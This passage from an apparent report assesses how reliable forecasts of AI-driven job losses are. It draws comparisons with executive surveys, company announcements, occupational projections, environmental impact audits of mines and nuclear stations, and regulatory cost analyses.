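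The two surveys also differ on where the losses will fall. In the US survey, about three quarters of the expected losses were in finance and high-skill services. In Britain, the sectors expecting the largest cuts were wholesale and retail, at 2.0%, and hotels and restaurants. The surveys cover different countries and periods, with one asking about the next year and the other about the next three years. Still, a forecast for an industry could change a lot depending on which survey it used.

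### Scoring the AI forecasts

Most of these forecasts can't be checked until 2028 or later, but one can be checked soon. Baslandze and colleagues weighted their sample to represent the US economy and calculated that executives expected AI to remove about 502,000 jobs in 2026, a little under 0.4% of the workforce (with a 95% confidence interval of 262,000 to 741,000). The interval accounts for how far these 734 executives might differ from executives in general, but not for the possibility that executives in general are wrong.

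The losses recorded so far are much smaller. Employers had blamed AI for 142,393 announced job cuts by the end of November. Goldman's net estimate of about 11,000 jobs lost a month is closer to what the executives were asked. At that rate, the loss would be 132,000 over a full year, and the executives would have overestimated it nearly fourfold. This comparison is far from final because Goldman's estimate dates from June and covers only some industries.

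Managers expect AI to affect their headcount much more than it has so far, which would be consistent with an overestimate. Large firms in the Duke survey reported that AI had reduced their employment by 0.01% in 2025 but expected a 0.7% reduction over the next twelve months. Executives in the four-country survey also reported almost no effect so far and expected a noticeable one soon. Barrero found that managers usually assume current conditions will continue, but here they forecast a break with the recent past. Their record on ordinary sales forecasts therefore gives little idea of which way they will be wrong about AI.

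Managers' expectations are also still changing. Between February and April 2025, British executives expected AI to cut their employment by 0.8% over three years. Nine months later they expected 1.4%. The second forecast may be better, since AI systems had improved and the share of British firms using them had risen from 61% to 71%. But an agent who used the first forecast to decide whether to retrain would have relied on a figure that the same group of executives nearly doubled within a year.

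Information about AI may also change executives' forecasts. Baslandze and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Menkhoff in which firms that received information about AI's potential to raise productivity changed their beliefs and adopted more AI. A firm whose executives have just seen a vendor's presentation may therefore give a higher forecast than it would have a month earlier, and may then act on it.

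### Firms that named a number

A few companies have publicly said how many jobs AI would replace, early enough for outsiders to check the forecast against later events. These cases don't show how often such forecasts are wrong, because a firm that reverses its cuts is more likely to make the news than one whose forecast comes true, and because a firm can make its own forecast come true by refusing to hire.

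IBM made one of the earliest forecasts of its own job losses from AI. In May 2023 its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Bloomberg that about 26,000 employees worked in back-office roles and that AI and automation could replace 30% of them within five years, which would be 7,800 jobs. At a steady pace, IBM would have replaced about 3,100 of those jobs after two years. Krishna told the *Wall Street Journal* at that point that AI had taken over the work of a couple of hundred people in human resources, and that IBM's total employment had risen because it had hired more programmers and salespeople. The forecast looks too high, but it hasn't yet failed, because the two statements don't cover the same departments and the five years run until 2028.

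The Swedish payments company Klarna was more accurate about its headcount than about its customer service. In February 2024 it said that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. That summer its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the workforce had shrunk from about 5,000 to 3,800 in a year and could reach 2,000 without layoffs, because the company was not replacing people who left. By November 2025 it had about 2,900 employees, roughly halfway from 3,800 to 2,000.

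But in May 2025 Siemiatkowski had said that Klarna's focus on cost had lowered the quality of its support, and the company began recruiting people to answer customers again. Klarna used outside contractors for much of this work, so the reversal would barely have changed its own headcount. An auditor who checked only the payroll figure would have concluded that the forecast was on track.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia is the closest real case to the invented firm. In July 2025 the bank announced it would cut 45 customer-service roles after introducing an AI voice system, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying calls were rising and the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the case to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank reversed the decision and apologised, admitting that its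 assessment had not considered everything relevant and that the 45 roles were not redundant.

A simple calculation would have raised doubts about the bank's plan before the bank announced it. If an average call takes 10 minutes, 2,000 calls take about 333 hours, or a week's work for about nine people. Even with generous allowances for breaks, quiet periods and paperwork, that is well short of 45 people. The affected staff may have had other duties that the system was also meant to take over, but the bank would have had to name those duties. The bank also had call logs that could show whether the fall in calls was lasting.

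## How past forecasts of automation turned out

Commonwealth Bank's forecast proved wrong within weeks, but most automation forecasts take years to check. The best-known ones cover occupations or whole countries instead of single firms, and several are now old enough to compare with what happened. Past forecasters were noticeably better at predicting how occupations would rank, from least to most affected, than at predicting how many jobs would be lost or when.

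### Where the 47% came from

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of computerisation. They began by labelling by hand the 70 occupations they felt most sure about, with help from machine-learning researchers. They read each occupation's O\*NET task list and gave the occupation a 1 if they thought the computer-controlled equipment of the day, given enough data, could do every task, and a 0 otherwise.

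They then described 702 occupations, covering 97% of US jobs, using nine O\*NET ratings. The ratings measured three things that were hard for computers to do: handling objects in awkward spaces, being creative, and dealing with people. They trained a statistical classifier on the ratings and labels of the 70 labelled occupations, then used it to estimate every occupation's probability of computerisation. They classed occupations above 0.7 as high risk, and these held 47% of the jobs. Another 19% of jobs were in occupations between 0.3 and 0.7.

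To test the classifier, Frey and Osborne fitted it on half of the 70 occupations they had labelled, predicted the labels of the other half, and repeated this with 100 random splits. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, the classifier gave the first a higher probability of automation about 89% of the time. The labels therefore followed a consistent pattern, but they could still have been wrong, since nobody could yet compare them with what machines went on to do. The 70 were also the clearest cases, so the classifier was probably less reliable on the other 632.

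Frey and Osborne's estimate that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation is hard to score because it has no firm date. They wrote that the jobs were potentially automatable over "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They did not estimate how many jobs would actually be lost, because they left out wages, equipment prices, regulation and public acceptance. Many readers took the 47% as a forecast of job losses anyway. That forecast has failed so far, since US employment rose from about 143 million in 2010 to 170 million in 2025. The claim that machines could do these jobs can't be settled until about 2033.

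Other economists objected that machines take over tasks, not whole occupations. *The risk of automation for jobs in OECD countries* argues that occupations labelled high-risk often still contain many tasks that are hard to automate, so the 47% may be too high. Hyee, writing for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reports a later task-based estimate that put 14% of jobs at high risk on average across countries, and 10% in the United States. Changing the method alone cut the US figure by nearly four fifths.

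### Did the high-risk occupations shrink?

OECD economists used a 2012 survey of adults' skills to estimate the share of jobs at high risk of automation in each of 38 occupation groups. The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) compares those estimates with employment growth in 21 countries from 2012 to 2019.

Employment grew by 6% in the riskier half of the occupations and by 18% in the safer half, so the ratings did separate slower-growing occupations from faster-growing ones. But few occupations shrank. The brief names six and describes them all as high-risk, although its ranking puts one of them, sales workers, just below the average risk. Food preparation assistants had the highest rating, with 50% of their jobs at high risk, but they were the second-fastest-growing group, after computing professionals.

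Countries with a larger share of jobs rated at high risk did not have slower job growth, although the share ranged from 6.5% in Norway to 34.6% in Slovakia. The OECD suggests that automation may have raised productivity, lowered prices and so increased demand, which is the effect d represents in the headcount formula.

Even the result for occupations is weaker than it looks. The ratings rest on 2012 data, but the OECD published them in 2018, when most of the period had passed. The brief also does not compare the occupations' growth with their growth before 2012. If clerical and craft jobs were already growing slowly, a forecast that extended earlier trends might have ranked the occupations about as well as the ratings did.

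### Ten-year projections for threatened occupations

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes projections with fixed start and end dates, which makes them much easier to check against outcomes. In 2022 the Bureau reviewed 27 occupations that well-known writers on automation had used as examples of threatened jobs. These occupations employed about a fifth of US workers. From 2008 to 2018 their employment grew by 7.5%, close to the 7.8% the Bureau had projected and slightly faster than total US employment, which grew by 6.6%.

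The total was close because large errors cancelled out. Ten of the occupations, such as truck drivers and translators, had seen little effect from earlier computers, and they gained about 690,000 more jobs than projected. The rest, such as programmers and cashiers, ended up about 790,000 short. The misses on single occupations could be very large:

| Occupation | Projected change, 2008–18 | Actual change, 2008–18 |
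|---|---|---|
| Interpreters and translators | +22% | +49% |
| Customer service representatives | +18% | +32% |
| Labourers and freight movers | −1% | +27% |
| Reservation and ticket agents | +8% | −21% |
| Computer programmers | −3% | −41% |
| Telemarketers | −11% | −51% |

The review gives projected and actual growth for 26 occupations. The median gap between the two is about 13 percentage points over the ten years. The Bureau got the direction wrong for ten of the 26, though employment in two of those barely changed. It did better at ranking the occupations by growth, with a rank correlation of about 0.53, where 1 would be a perfect ranking and 0 no relation. Some of the errors may come from changes in how the Bureau classifies jobs, which the review warns about.

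The large declines also had causes that writers on automation had not stressed. The Bureau's economists attribute the fall in the number of programmers mostly to offshoring, and the fall in telemarketers to "do not call" registries and caller ID. A writer who predicted that telemarketers would lose their jobs to automation correctly forecast the decline but not its cause.

After being too pessimistic about customer service representatives for one decade, the Bureau has so far been too optimistic about them for the next. In its 2019–29 projections, it expected their number to fall by 2%, from 3.02 million to 2.96 million. Its latest projections start from 2.67 million in 2025, so the occupation had already shrunk by nearly 12% with four years to go.

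The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Projections Evaluation*, which covers 2014 to 2024, reports that the Bureau predicted the right direction of employment change for 86% of occupational groups. But 18 of the 22 major groups grew, so a forecaster who predicted growth for all of them would have been right 82% of the time. The Bureau expected average growth of 6.5%, and the actual figure was 12.9%. It attributes the difference to the recoveries from the 2008 recession and the pandemic, neither of which its method tries to predict.

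The evaluation also compares the projections with a naive method that assumes each occupation keeps its share of total employment for ten years. Across detailed occupations, the Bureau's errors in those shares add up to 19.6 percentage points, against 21.1 for the naive method. The Bureau was closer for 475 of 820 occupations. Its research on each occupation therefore reduced the total error by only about 7%. The Bureau had a bigger advantage in factory production, where it missed by 0.29 points and the naive method by 0.84, and in office support, where it missed by 1.44 points and the naive method by 2.07. Machines have been changing both kinds of work for a long time, and slow declines like these seem to be the easiest to foresee.

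Veneri (1997) found that the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections to 1995 got the direction of change right for all nine major occupation groups but were too conservative. Rosenthal (1999), in *The quality of BLS projections*, concluded that the Bureau had projected broad trends fairly well but had not become more accurate over time.

### Radiologists after ten years

Hinton's 2016 prediction about radiologists is easier to score than the 47% estimate, because it named an occupation and set a limit of ten years, which has now passed. Some radiologists made similar predictions, including one in a leading radiology journal that the specialty might soon not exist.

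The American Medical Association counted 36,493 US radiologists working mainly in patient care in 2016 and 37,068 in 2019. The economist Christoph Herpfer, quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, says the number of active radiologists has grown by about 10% in the past ten years. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. There is also a shortage of the technologists who run the scanners. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) reports that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer of them than a labour market of its size should have.

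Demand for scans has grown because more Americans have gained health insurance and the population is ageing. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurers, also pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Radiologists' share of US physicians fell from 4.55% in 2010 to 4.26% in 2019, but that decline began before Hinton made his forecast.

In 2025 Hinton said that his 2016 prediction on radiology covered only image analysis. On that reading, it was a forecast about one task in the job, and it was much closer to the truth. But his advice to stop training radiologists makes sense only if the jobs would disappear too. A medical student who followed it in 2016 would have given up a career in which employers now struggle to fill posts.

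### Forecasts that were too cautious

Recent forecasters have mostly underestimated what AI would be able to do, although people often cite radiologists as proof that predictions about AI run ahead of events. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own. Superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. What they expected in six months took six to 18 months.

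Some forecasts of AI progress were far too low. Todd had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July.

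How accurate past forecasts look depends partly on which ones are scored. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions, and four of the five it had graded by August were wrong, including Hinton's. Todd mostly scored panel forecasts of test results and revenue, where forecasters don't gain attention by exaggerating. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) graded their own scenario of very fast progress. It estimated that the measurable parts were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, or about 75% after a July update.

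Employment is the exception, because Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on jobs by now. The share of work tasks that people do with AI's help reached 5.7% at the end of 2025, above the typical forecast of 4%, but that error was much smaller than the one on mathematics. A forecaster could therefore have badly underestimated the technology and still been right about jobs.

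### Forecasts still open

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years. At a steady rate of decline, about 14% of those jobs would be gone by June 2026. In the payroll data discussed earlier, employment fell 11% among workers aged 22 to 25 in the more exposed occupations, but over three and a half years. Although that is slower than a steady decline would require, it does not refute Amodei's forecast, because he may expect most of the losses to come late.

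Amodei's warning will also be hard to check in 2030, because it includes the word "could" and no official statistic counts entry-level office jobs. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Amodei has more recently argued that AI may transform and expand some kinds of work as well as replace them.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics forecasts far milder losses for the same kind of work, even though it now considers AI explicitly. *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (2025) explains its approach using case studies of individual occupations. The Bureau expects office and administrative support to lose 3.9% of its jobs, or about 762,000, from 2024 to 2034. That group includes many entry-level office jobs, so Amodei's warning and the Bureau's projection can hardly both come true.

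### What the old record is worth now

None of these checks followed an individual firm, and most end before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The timing matters most for the ranking of occupations, because different technologies threaten different jobs. Frey and Osborne found that low-paid workers with little education faced the highest risk, and they expected creative work to be safe for decades. More recently, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that exposure to current AI is higher in better-paid occupations, and that demand for easily replaced skills such as writing and translation fell by 20% to 50% on online freelance platforms. Translators were among the fastest-growing of the 27 "threatened" occupations between 2008 and 2018, when machine translation was already improving quickly, so in 2022 that record would have been a very misleading guide to later demand for translation.

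The evidence on the size of job losses carries over better, because most of the reasons jobs lasted longer than predicted still apply. Like radiologists, support agents do several kinds of task and may face growing demand. But some older forecasts failed because the technology came late, as with driverless trucks, and Todd's scoring suggests that forecasters should count on such delays much less now. Past overestimates of job loss are therefore a poor reason to cut a new forecast by a fixed fraction.

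The invented firm can still use the record to judge how wide its range should be. The Bureau's 26 occupations are a rough reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases. Their median miss of 13 points would be about 50 of the firm's 400 agents, slightly more than the 48 posts in its middle case. Forecasting one year instead of ten should make the firm's error smaller, but forecasting for one employer instead of a whole occupation makes it larger.

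## How accurate environmental impact assessments have been

The occupational forecasts came from people with no say over what employers did. In an environmental impact assessment, as in a workforce impact assessment, the company making the change writes the forecast. A company usually has to carry out an environmental impact assessment before it can open a mine or build a power station, and its predictions often include how many jobs the project will create. Officials review the predictions and advise ministers, who decide whether the project can go ahead. Researchers have sometimes gone back years later to compare the forecasts with what happened, which they call a predictive audit.

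### Forecasts too vague to be wrong

In the 1980s, an auditor checked 239 forecasts from a cross-section of 29 US environmental impact statements. Few of the forecasts were inaccurate, and even fewer effects were unexpected. But only 30% were clearly close to what happened, and almost as many were rated "accurate" mainly because they were vague. If the invented firm wrote that its AI system "may have some effect on support staffing", an auditor would have to call that accurate whether the firm lost 5 jobs or 150.

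Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000), in *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, tried to check 865 predictions from 28 UK projects using site visits, interviews and documents. They could audit only 488 (56%), and judged 79% of those accurate or nearly accurate. They could not audit the other 377 because they lacked data, the prediction was too ambiguous, or its timing ruled out a check.

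The auditors confirmed 44% of all 865 predictions and found 12% to be wrong. They could not audit the remaining 44%, so the true accuracy rate could be anywhere from 44% to 88%. The unauditable predictions may well have been less accurate than the others, since a developer who was confident of a number had less reason to be vague.

Wood and colleagues found only six effects that nobody had predicted, so developers seem to be good at listing the kinds of effect a project will have. Firms filling in the tick-box AI assessments have to do little more than that, and doing it well would not show that they could forecast how many jobs will be lost.

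### The jobs that mines promised

Job forecasts are easier to check because they contain a number. They also influence decisions, since officials often weigh a mine's jobs against the damage it will do. In *Does regulation delay mines?*, Collard, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) audited 27 mines in British Columbia, Canada, approved since 1995 and due to open by 2022. They took each mine's job forecast from its assessment documents and looked for the actual figures in company accounts, government reports and news stories.

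They then compared the two for each year the mine was supposed to be operating. A mine that had not opened yet scored zero for that year. They assumed that a temporarily closed mine kept ten employees. They stopped counting at the forecast closing date, even if the mine was still producing.

The paper's abstract puts employment 82% below forecast, but its full results give 88%, which is also the figure that Al Bouchi, Collard and Dempsey (2025) use in a later policy brief, *Accountability and Transparency in British Columbia's Mining Sector*. The 88% is an average over 17 mines, 13 of which never opened and so count as 100% below forecast. Only four mines had both operated and left enough data:

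| Mine | Forecast jobs | Actual jobs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willow Creek (coal) | 110 | 21 | −81% |
| Red Chris (copper and gold) | 293 | 240 | −18% |
| Swamp Point (building aggregate) | 50 | 0 | −100% |
| Mt. Milligan (copper and gold) | 400 | 443 | +11% |
| All four | 853 | 704 | −17% |

The four percentages average −47%. (The paper's text gives this as 53% fewer workers than forecast, but 53% is the share of the forecast workforce that the mines employed.) This average gives a quarry with 50 forecast jobs the same weight as a mine with 400. Total employment was only 17% below the total forecast.

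The 88% figure is the better guide to how many of the promised jobs appeared on time after the government approved a mine. The four operating mines better show whether a company can forecast the staff of a mine that does open, though four is far too few to settle it. Late opening also explains some of the gap at those four. Red Chris opened in 2015 instead of 2007, and the auditors entered zeros for the years in between, so the mine probably employed well over the forecast 293 people once it was running.

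The ten mines missing from the average had all operated. Companies in the province don't have to report employment at each mine, and the auditors left out any mine with figures for less than 80% of its years. Mines that never opened were easy to include because they employed nobody. If all ten missing mines had matched their forecasts exactly, the average shortfall across the 27 would still have been about 55%. Missing data therefore can't explain the whole result, but the 88% could be far too high.

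An earlier audit avoids the problem of unopened mines because all three coal mines it studied had operated. *Years late and millions short* (Collard, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023) found that the mines delivered 59% of the forecast employment and 34% of the forecast tax. According to CTV News' *B.C. coal mines' economic impact overstated, thwarting environmental analysis*, the mines were Willow Creek, Wolverine and Brule, and the audit covered 1999 to 2019. The 59% is uncertain, because in the later audit the researchers judged the employment records for Wolverine and Brule too patchy to average.

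The mining industry objected that the audit covered an unfair period. Michael Goehring, who heads the province's mining association, told the Canadian Press that companies had left coal in the ground when prices fell and dug it up after 2019. Conuma Resources, which has run the three mines since 2016, did not dispute the audit's numbers but said that higher coal prices had since narrowed the gap. It employed 1,073 people in early 2023, up from 802 in 2020. That is more than the 565 jobs originally forecast for the three mines combined, although Conuma's total may include staff at other sites.

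This suggests that the mines fell short mainly because they opened late and closed for long periods, and less because they needed few workers while running. Willow Creek opened seven years late and has spent eight years shut. Goehring is right that the jobs can still arrive, but the assessments gave dates, and a job at Willow Creek in 2021 did not help someone who needed work there in 2000.

### Two nuclear power stations

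The best data come from two English nuclear power stations, where researchers tracked the effects on local people during construction. At Sizewell B, in Suffolk, the developer paid for monitoring throughout the eight years of building, so researchers could check nearly all the testable predictions about jobs, traffic and other local effects. *Auditing the Socio-economic Impacts of a Major Construction Project* (Chadwick and Glasson, 1999) found that for 60% of these predictions the outcome was within the forecast range or within 20% of the forecast value, but one in seven missed by more than 50%.

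The errors at Sizewell B, unlike those at the mines, were not consistently too high or too low. The developer had presented its predictions at a public inquiry, where opponents could challenge them, and this may have discouraged exaggeration. But this was only one project, with 69 predictions, as Glasson (2024) notes in *The evolving approach to the assessment of the local socio-economic impacts*.

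The energy company EDF badly underestimated the peak workforce needed to build Hinkley Point C, a power station in Somerset. When the government approved the station in 2013, EDF expected at most 5,600 workers on site. Oxford Brookes University's *Hinkley Point C Peak Construction* (2024) lists the later forecasts and counts. During the first years of building, the workforce was only slightly above forecast, so an early check would have found little wrong. In 2022 EDF raised the expected peak to 8,600. By the winter of 2023 there were 10,590 workers, 89% more than the original forecast and 23% more than the new one.

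The number of people on site kept rising, to about 12,000 in May 2025, with another 3,000 expected within a year (Morby, 2025, *Hinkley Point C hits peak build with 26,000 jobs*). In December, Morgan (2025, *New film unveils what happens 'after dark' at Hinkley Point C*) reported more than 14,000 people working on the station. Some of them may have worked elsewhere, but if most were on site, the workforce had reached about two and a half times the original forecast.

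EDF forecast the share of local workers much more accurately than the total workforce. It expected 38% of workers to have lived within about 90 minutes' travel before they took the job, and the actual share stayed between 34% and 36%. The Oxford Brookes researchers gave this forecast their top rating and the total workforce forecast their second-worst. Counting good ratings would hide how much the error in the total mattered, because EDF's forecasts for housing and transport depended on it. Similarly, at the invented firm, a correct forecast that 80% of the lost posts would go through attrition would be of little use if the firm lost 150 posts instead of 48.

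EDF also beat its target of 1,000 apprentices, training 1,740, according to World Nuclear News' *EDF highlights Hinkley Point C's positive impacts* (2026). But in the summer of 2024 only 2.8% of the workforce had previously been unemployed, against a target of 8%. EDF could largely decide how many apprentices to take on, but it had less control over who applied for the other jobs or how many workers the station would need.

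### Why the forecasts missed

Many of the largest errors in job forecasts arose because developers later changed or stopped their projects. At Sizewell B, the developer added a 1,200-metre wall to protect the site from water and needed more workers late in construction. At Hinkley Point C, building work overlapped with the installation of pipes, cables and machinery far more than EDF had planned, so two large groups of workers were on site together. In British Columbia, the owners of the Ruby Creek mine stopped construction in 2008 as the price of molybdenum fell.

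The stated reason for an error may also be incomplete. West Somerset Free Press' *Workforce building Hinkley Point C could reach three times forecast number* reported that EDF blamed the pandemic when it told councils about the increase to 8,600. But the Oxford Brookes researchers trace the increase to an internal EDF review in 2019, before the pandemic. That review found the original number too low to keep the work safe and on schedule.

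A forecast can also get the number of workers roughly right but be wrong about who they are. Glasson describes a small wind farm off Aberdeen, where the developer predicted about 150 local construction jobs a year. About 200 people a year worked on its offshore construction, but around 80% came from other European countries, mostly the Netherlands, and only about 10% were British. The specialist firms that install turbines had brought their own crews, who lived on the ships. Similarly, an AI assessment could correctly forecast ten new jobs maintaining the system but fail to predict that the vendor would fill them in another country.

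Al Bouchi and colleagues interviewed 12 people who work on mining or its regulation, one of whom blamed "optimism bias" for the inflated benefits. That explanation fits both the mines and Hinkley Point C, because in each case the error in the developer's jobs forecast made the project look better. Mine owners had reason to promise many jobs. At Hinkley Point C the developer forecast too few, and a plan for a quick, cheap power station assumes a small workforce. The station's expected start-up date has slipped from 2025 to 2030, and EDF now expects it to cost £31–34 billion in 2015 prices, up from £26 billion.

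The evidence doesn't show whether the forecasts were wrong because of optimism or bad luck. Companies most often cited commodity prices as the reason mines opened late or not at all. An honest forecaster could also have failed to predict those prices, but would have given a range. Al Bouchi and colleagues report that mining forecasts tend to leave out risk, and they recommend that companies publish ranges and base new forecasts on the record of similar mines.

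### Why so few people check

In impact assessment, follow-up means checking and acting on a project's effects after approval. In *Distilling and applying criteria for best practice EIA follow-up*, Pinto, Morrison-Saunders and colleagues note that academics have audited projects for decades, but as research outside the official process. Developers and regulators have largely neglected follow-up, and the academics who do it have not agreed on a method. The lack of an agreed method is one reason to be careful with the percentages above. Chadwick and Glasson accepted errors of up to 20%, while the Oxford Brookes unit allowed 10% in its first study of Hinkley Point C.

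Glasson lists the obstacles to checking an assessment's predictions. Follow-up costs money, the law has often not required it, and there is usually no independent auditor. An auditor may also find that the developer never defined what it was predicting or that nobody kept the records. The EU made monitoring mandatory only with rules adopted in 2014, which the UK put into its regulations in 2017.

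The people best placed to check the accuracy of these forecasts have little reason to do so. A company that builds only one mine has no later forecast to improve, and the officials have already made their decision. British Columbia's environmental assessment office told the Canadian Press that, since December 2019, developers have had to disclose possible overestimates during the assessment. But Al Bouchi and colleagues found in 2025 that no provincial agency was responsible for comparing forecasts with outcomes.

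Tennøy (2008), in *Consequences of EIA Prediction Uncertainty on Mitigation, Follow-Up and Post-Auditing*, argues that developers make later audits harder when they don't explain how they made a prediction or how uncertain it is. An auditor who knows that EDF forecast 5,600 workers can measure the error, but finding its cause also requires knowing how much EDF expected the construction phases to overlap.

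Follow-up has helped where people did it. Monitoring at Sizewell B showed that the larger workforce was pushing up demand for local housing, and the developer expanded its accommodation for workers by 50%. An accelerated training programme helped to keep local recruitment fairly high. At Hinkley Point C, councils couldn't cap the workforce because the original consent contained no limit, but they negotiated new agreements on accommodation and transport. The developer of Sizewell C, a near-copy of Hinkley Point C designed by EDF, has already published an updated workforce forecast for 2025 to 2028 that differs from the one in the station's consent (Sizewell C, 2025). A firm could update its forecast of job losses from an AI system in the same way when its plans change.

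### What carries over to AI

The invented firm may deploy its system a year late or never, just as many mines opened late or never opened. Suppose it forecasts 48 lost posts, then cancels the project after a poor pilot. An auditor could count the forecast as wrong by 48 or leave it out of the record, and the mine audits show how much that choice can change an average. The firm can avoid this dispute by recording both the chance that it will deploy the system by the stated date and the number of posts it will lose if it does. With a 60% chance of deployment and 48 posts lost if it happens, the expected loss is about 29 posts.

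Hinkley Point C is a reason to forecast job losses for several dates instead of one. EDF's early numbers looked fine, and the error became obvious only as construction approached its peak. If the firm expects to lose 5 posts by March, 15 by June and 48 by December, losing 5 by March is very little evidence that the December forecast is right, because the system will hardly have started. But if the firm has lost 40 by June, the agents would know in time to act.

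If the firm keeps to the unit it named in its forecast, it also avoids a problem that arose at Hinkley Point C. Since 2023 EDF has counted people only if they were on site on at least five days in a 30-day period, for at least 37.5 hours in total. This rule gives slightly higher figures than the old method, so some of the apparent growth in the workforce in 2023 came from the change in counting. About 1,000 more people worked for the project nearby but off site.

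The size of the mines' errors does not carry over. Mining companies needed approval and had reason to promise jobs, while a firm that buys an AI system may want to hide losses from its staff, its union or the press. A reader who took the 59% from the coal mines and applied it to the firm's 48 lost posts would get 28, when the firm may well have understated the number to begin with. A firm that wants to impress investors with its savings has the opposite motive, so the direction of the bias depends on who will read the forecast. (Government agencies that forecast the effects of their own regulations have different motives again.)

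Before a mine opens, officials have read its forecast and could have refused permission, though in Canada they almost always grant it. Most firms can deploy an AI system without permission and without showing anyone an assessment, so a careless forecast is less likely to be challenged in time to correct it.

A new mine starts with no workers, so an auditor can count them a few years later and compare that number with the forecast. The greatest difference at the invented firm is that an auditor who finds 352 agents still has to estimate how many there would have been without the AI system. The environmental audits mostly avoided that problem, but they were often inconclusive because the forecast was vague or the records were missing.

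## How accurate regulatory impact analyses have been

A regulatory impact analysis is a government agency's forecast of a proposed rule's costs and benefits. US agencies have had to write them for major rules since 1981. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) plans to limit a pollutant, its economists estimate how many plants the rule will cover, how much those plants pollute now, how they will cut their emissions, and what the cuts will cost. Much of the data comes from the firms that will have to pay those costs.

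A regulatory impact analysis has to estimate what the plants would have done without the rule. A workforce impact assessment also needs a counterfactual, but a mine's job forecast does not.

### How often agencies were wrong

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, looked for rules with both an agency forecast and a detailed later study. They found 25, most of them from the EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety. Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, summarised nine newer studies with 34 comparisons, 12 of them about costs. Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, reviewed 28 studies of 13 EPA rules. The White House budget office did its own review in 2005, which Simpson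 (2011) describes in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*

| Review | Cost forecasts | Too high | Too low | About right | Could not tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington and colleagues | 25 | 12 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| White House budget office | 40 | 16 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Morgenstern | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Fraas and colleagues | 13 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

Harrington and colleagues, like Morgenstern, generally counted a forecast as about right if it was within 25% of the later estimate. In the journal version, *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (2000), total cost was overestimated for 14 of 28 rules and underestimated for 3. The abstract of the 1999 paper gives six underestimates, but that number is for cost per unit of pollution.

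Agencies seem to overestimate costs more often than they underestimate them, but the evidence is thinner than it looks in the table. Nine of the rules in the White House review came from Harrington and colleagues. Nine of the ten cost overestimates Morgenstern found come from two programmes: efficiency standards for five kinds of household appliance, and loans for sewage treatment in four states. Morgenstern also found that agencies overestimated benefits or effectiveness in 10 of 22 comparisons and underestimated them in 6.

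Simpson argues that even a reliable count of overestimates would not prove bias. Suppose five firms like the invented one each forecast 48 lost posts. Four lose 30 each, and the fifth, whose system works far better than expected, loses 120. Together they lose 240 posts, exactly as forecast, although four of the five forecasts were too high.

Averaging the ratio of forecast to outcome is also misleading. If one firm forecasts 48 job losses and has 24, and another forecasts 48 and has 72, their forecasts are right on average. But the ratios are 2 and 0.67, and from their average of 1.33 a reader would conclude that firms overestimate by a third.

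Simpson tried a regression instead, but found only 18 usable pairs of numbers in the whole literature. They gave no clear evidence of bias, but Simpson accepts in the journal version, *Do regulators overestimate the costs of regulation?* (2015), that such sparse and noisy data are only weak support for the view that agencies are unbiased. Simpson is more confident that the forecasts were often far off.

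### Where the errors came from

Fraas and colleagues found that firms complied differently than the EPA expected under 10 of the 13 rules. The EPA got the baseline wrong for eight rules and did not allow enough for new technology in six. Most forecasts had several of these faults.

One of the largest errors came from assuming that people would not change their behavior. US officials once estimated that a strict limit on hexachlorobenzene, a toxic chemical, would force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle. Farmers changed their practices, and only three cows had to be destroyed, according to Harrington and colleagues. The headcount formula has the same weakness if the forecaster assumes that managers will use the time saved only to cut posts.

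Morgenstern found that agencies had set the wrong baseline by relying on outdated information about firms, some of which had already cut their pollution because of state rules or voluntary programmes. The agencies then credited the new rule with reductions that had already happened, and so overestimated both its costs and its benefits. In an AI forecast, this error affects both the exposure score and the headcount expected without the system. If the invented firm's agents already use a chatbot to write up calls, the new system can't save that time again. Removing that task from the exposure score lowers the score from 60% to 45% and the middle-case forecast from 48 lost posts to 36.

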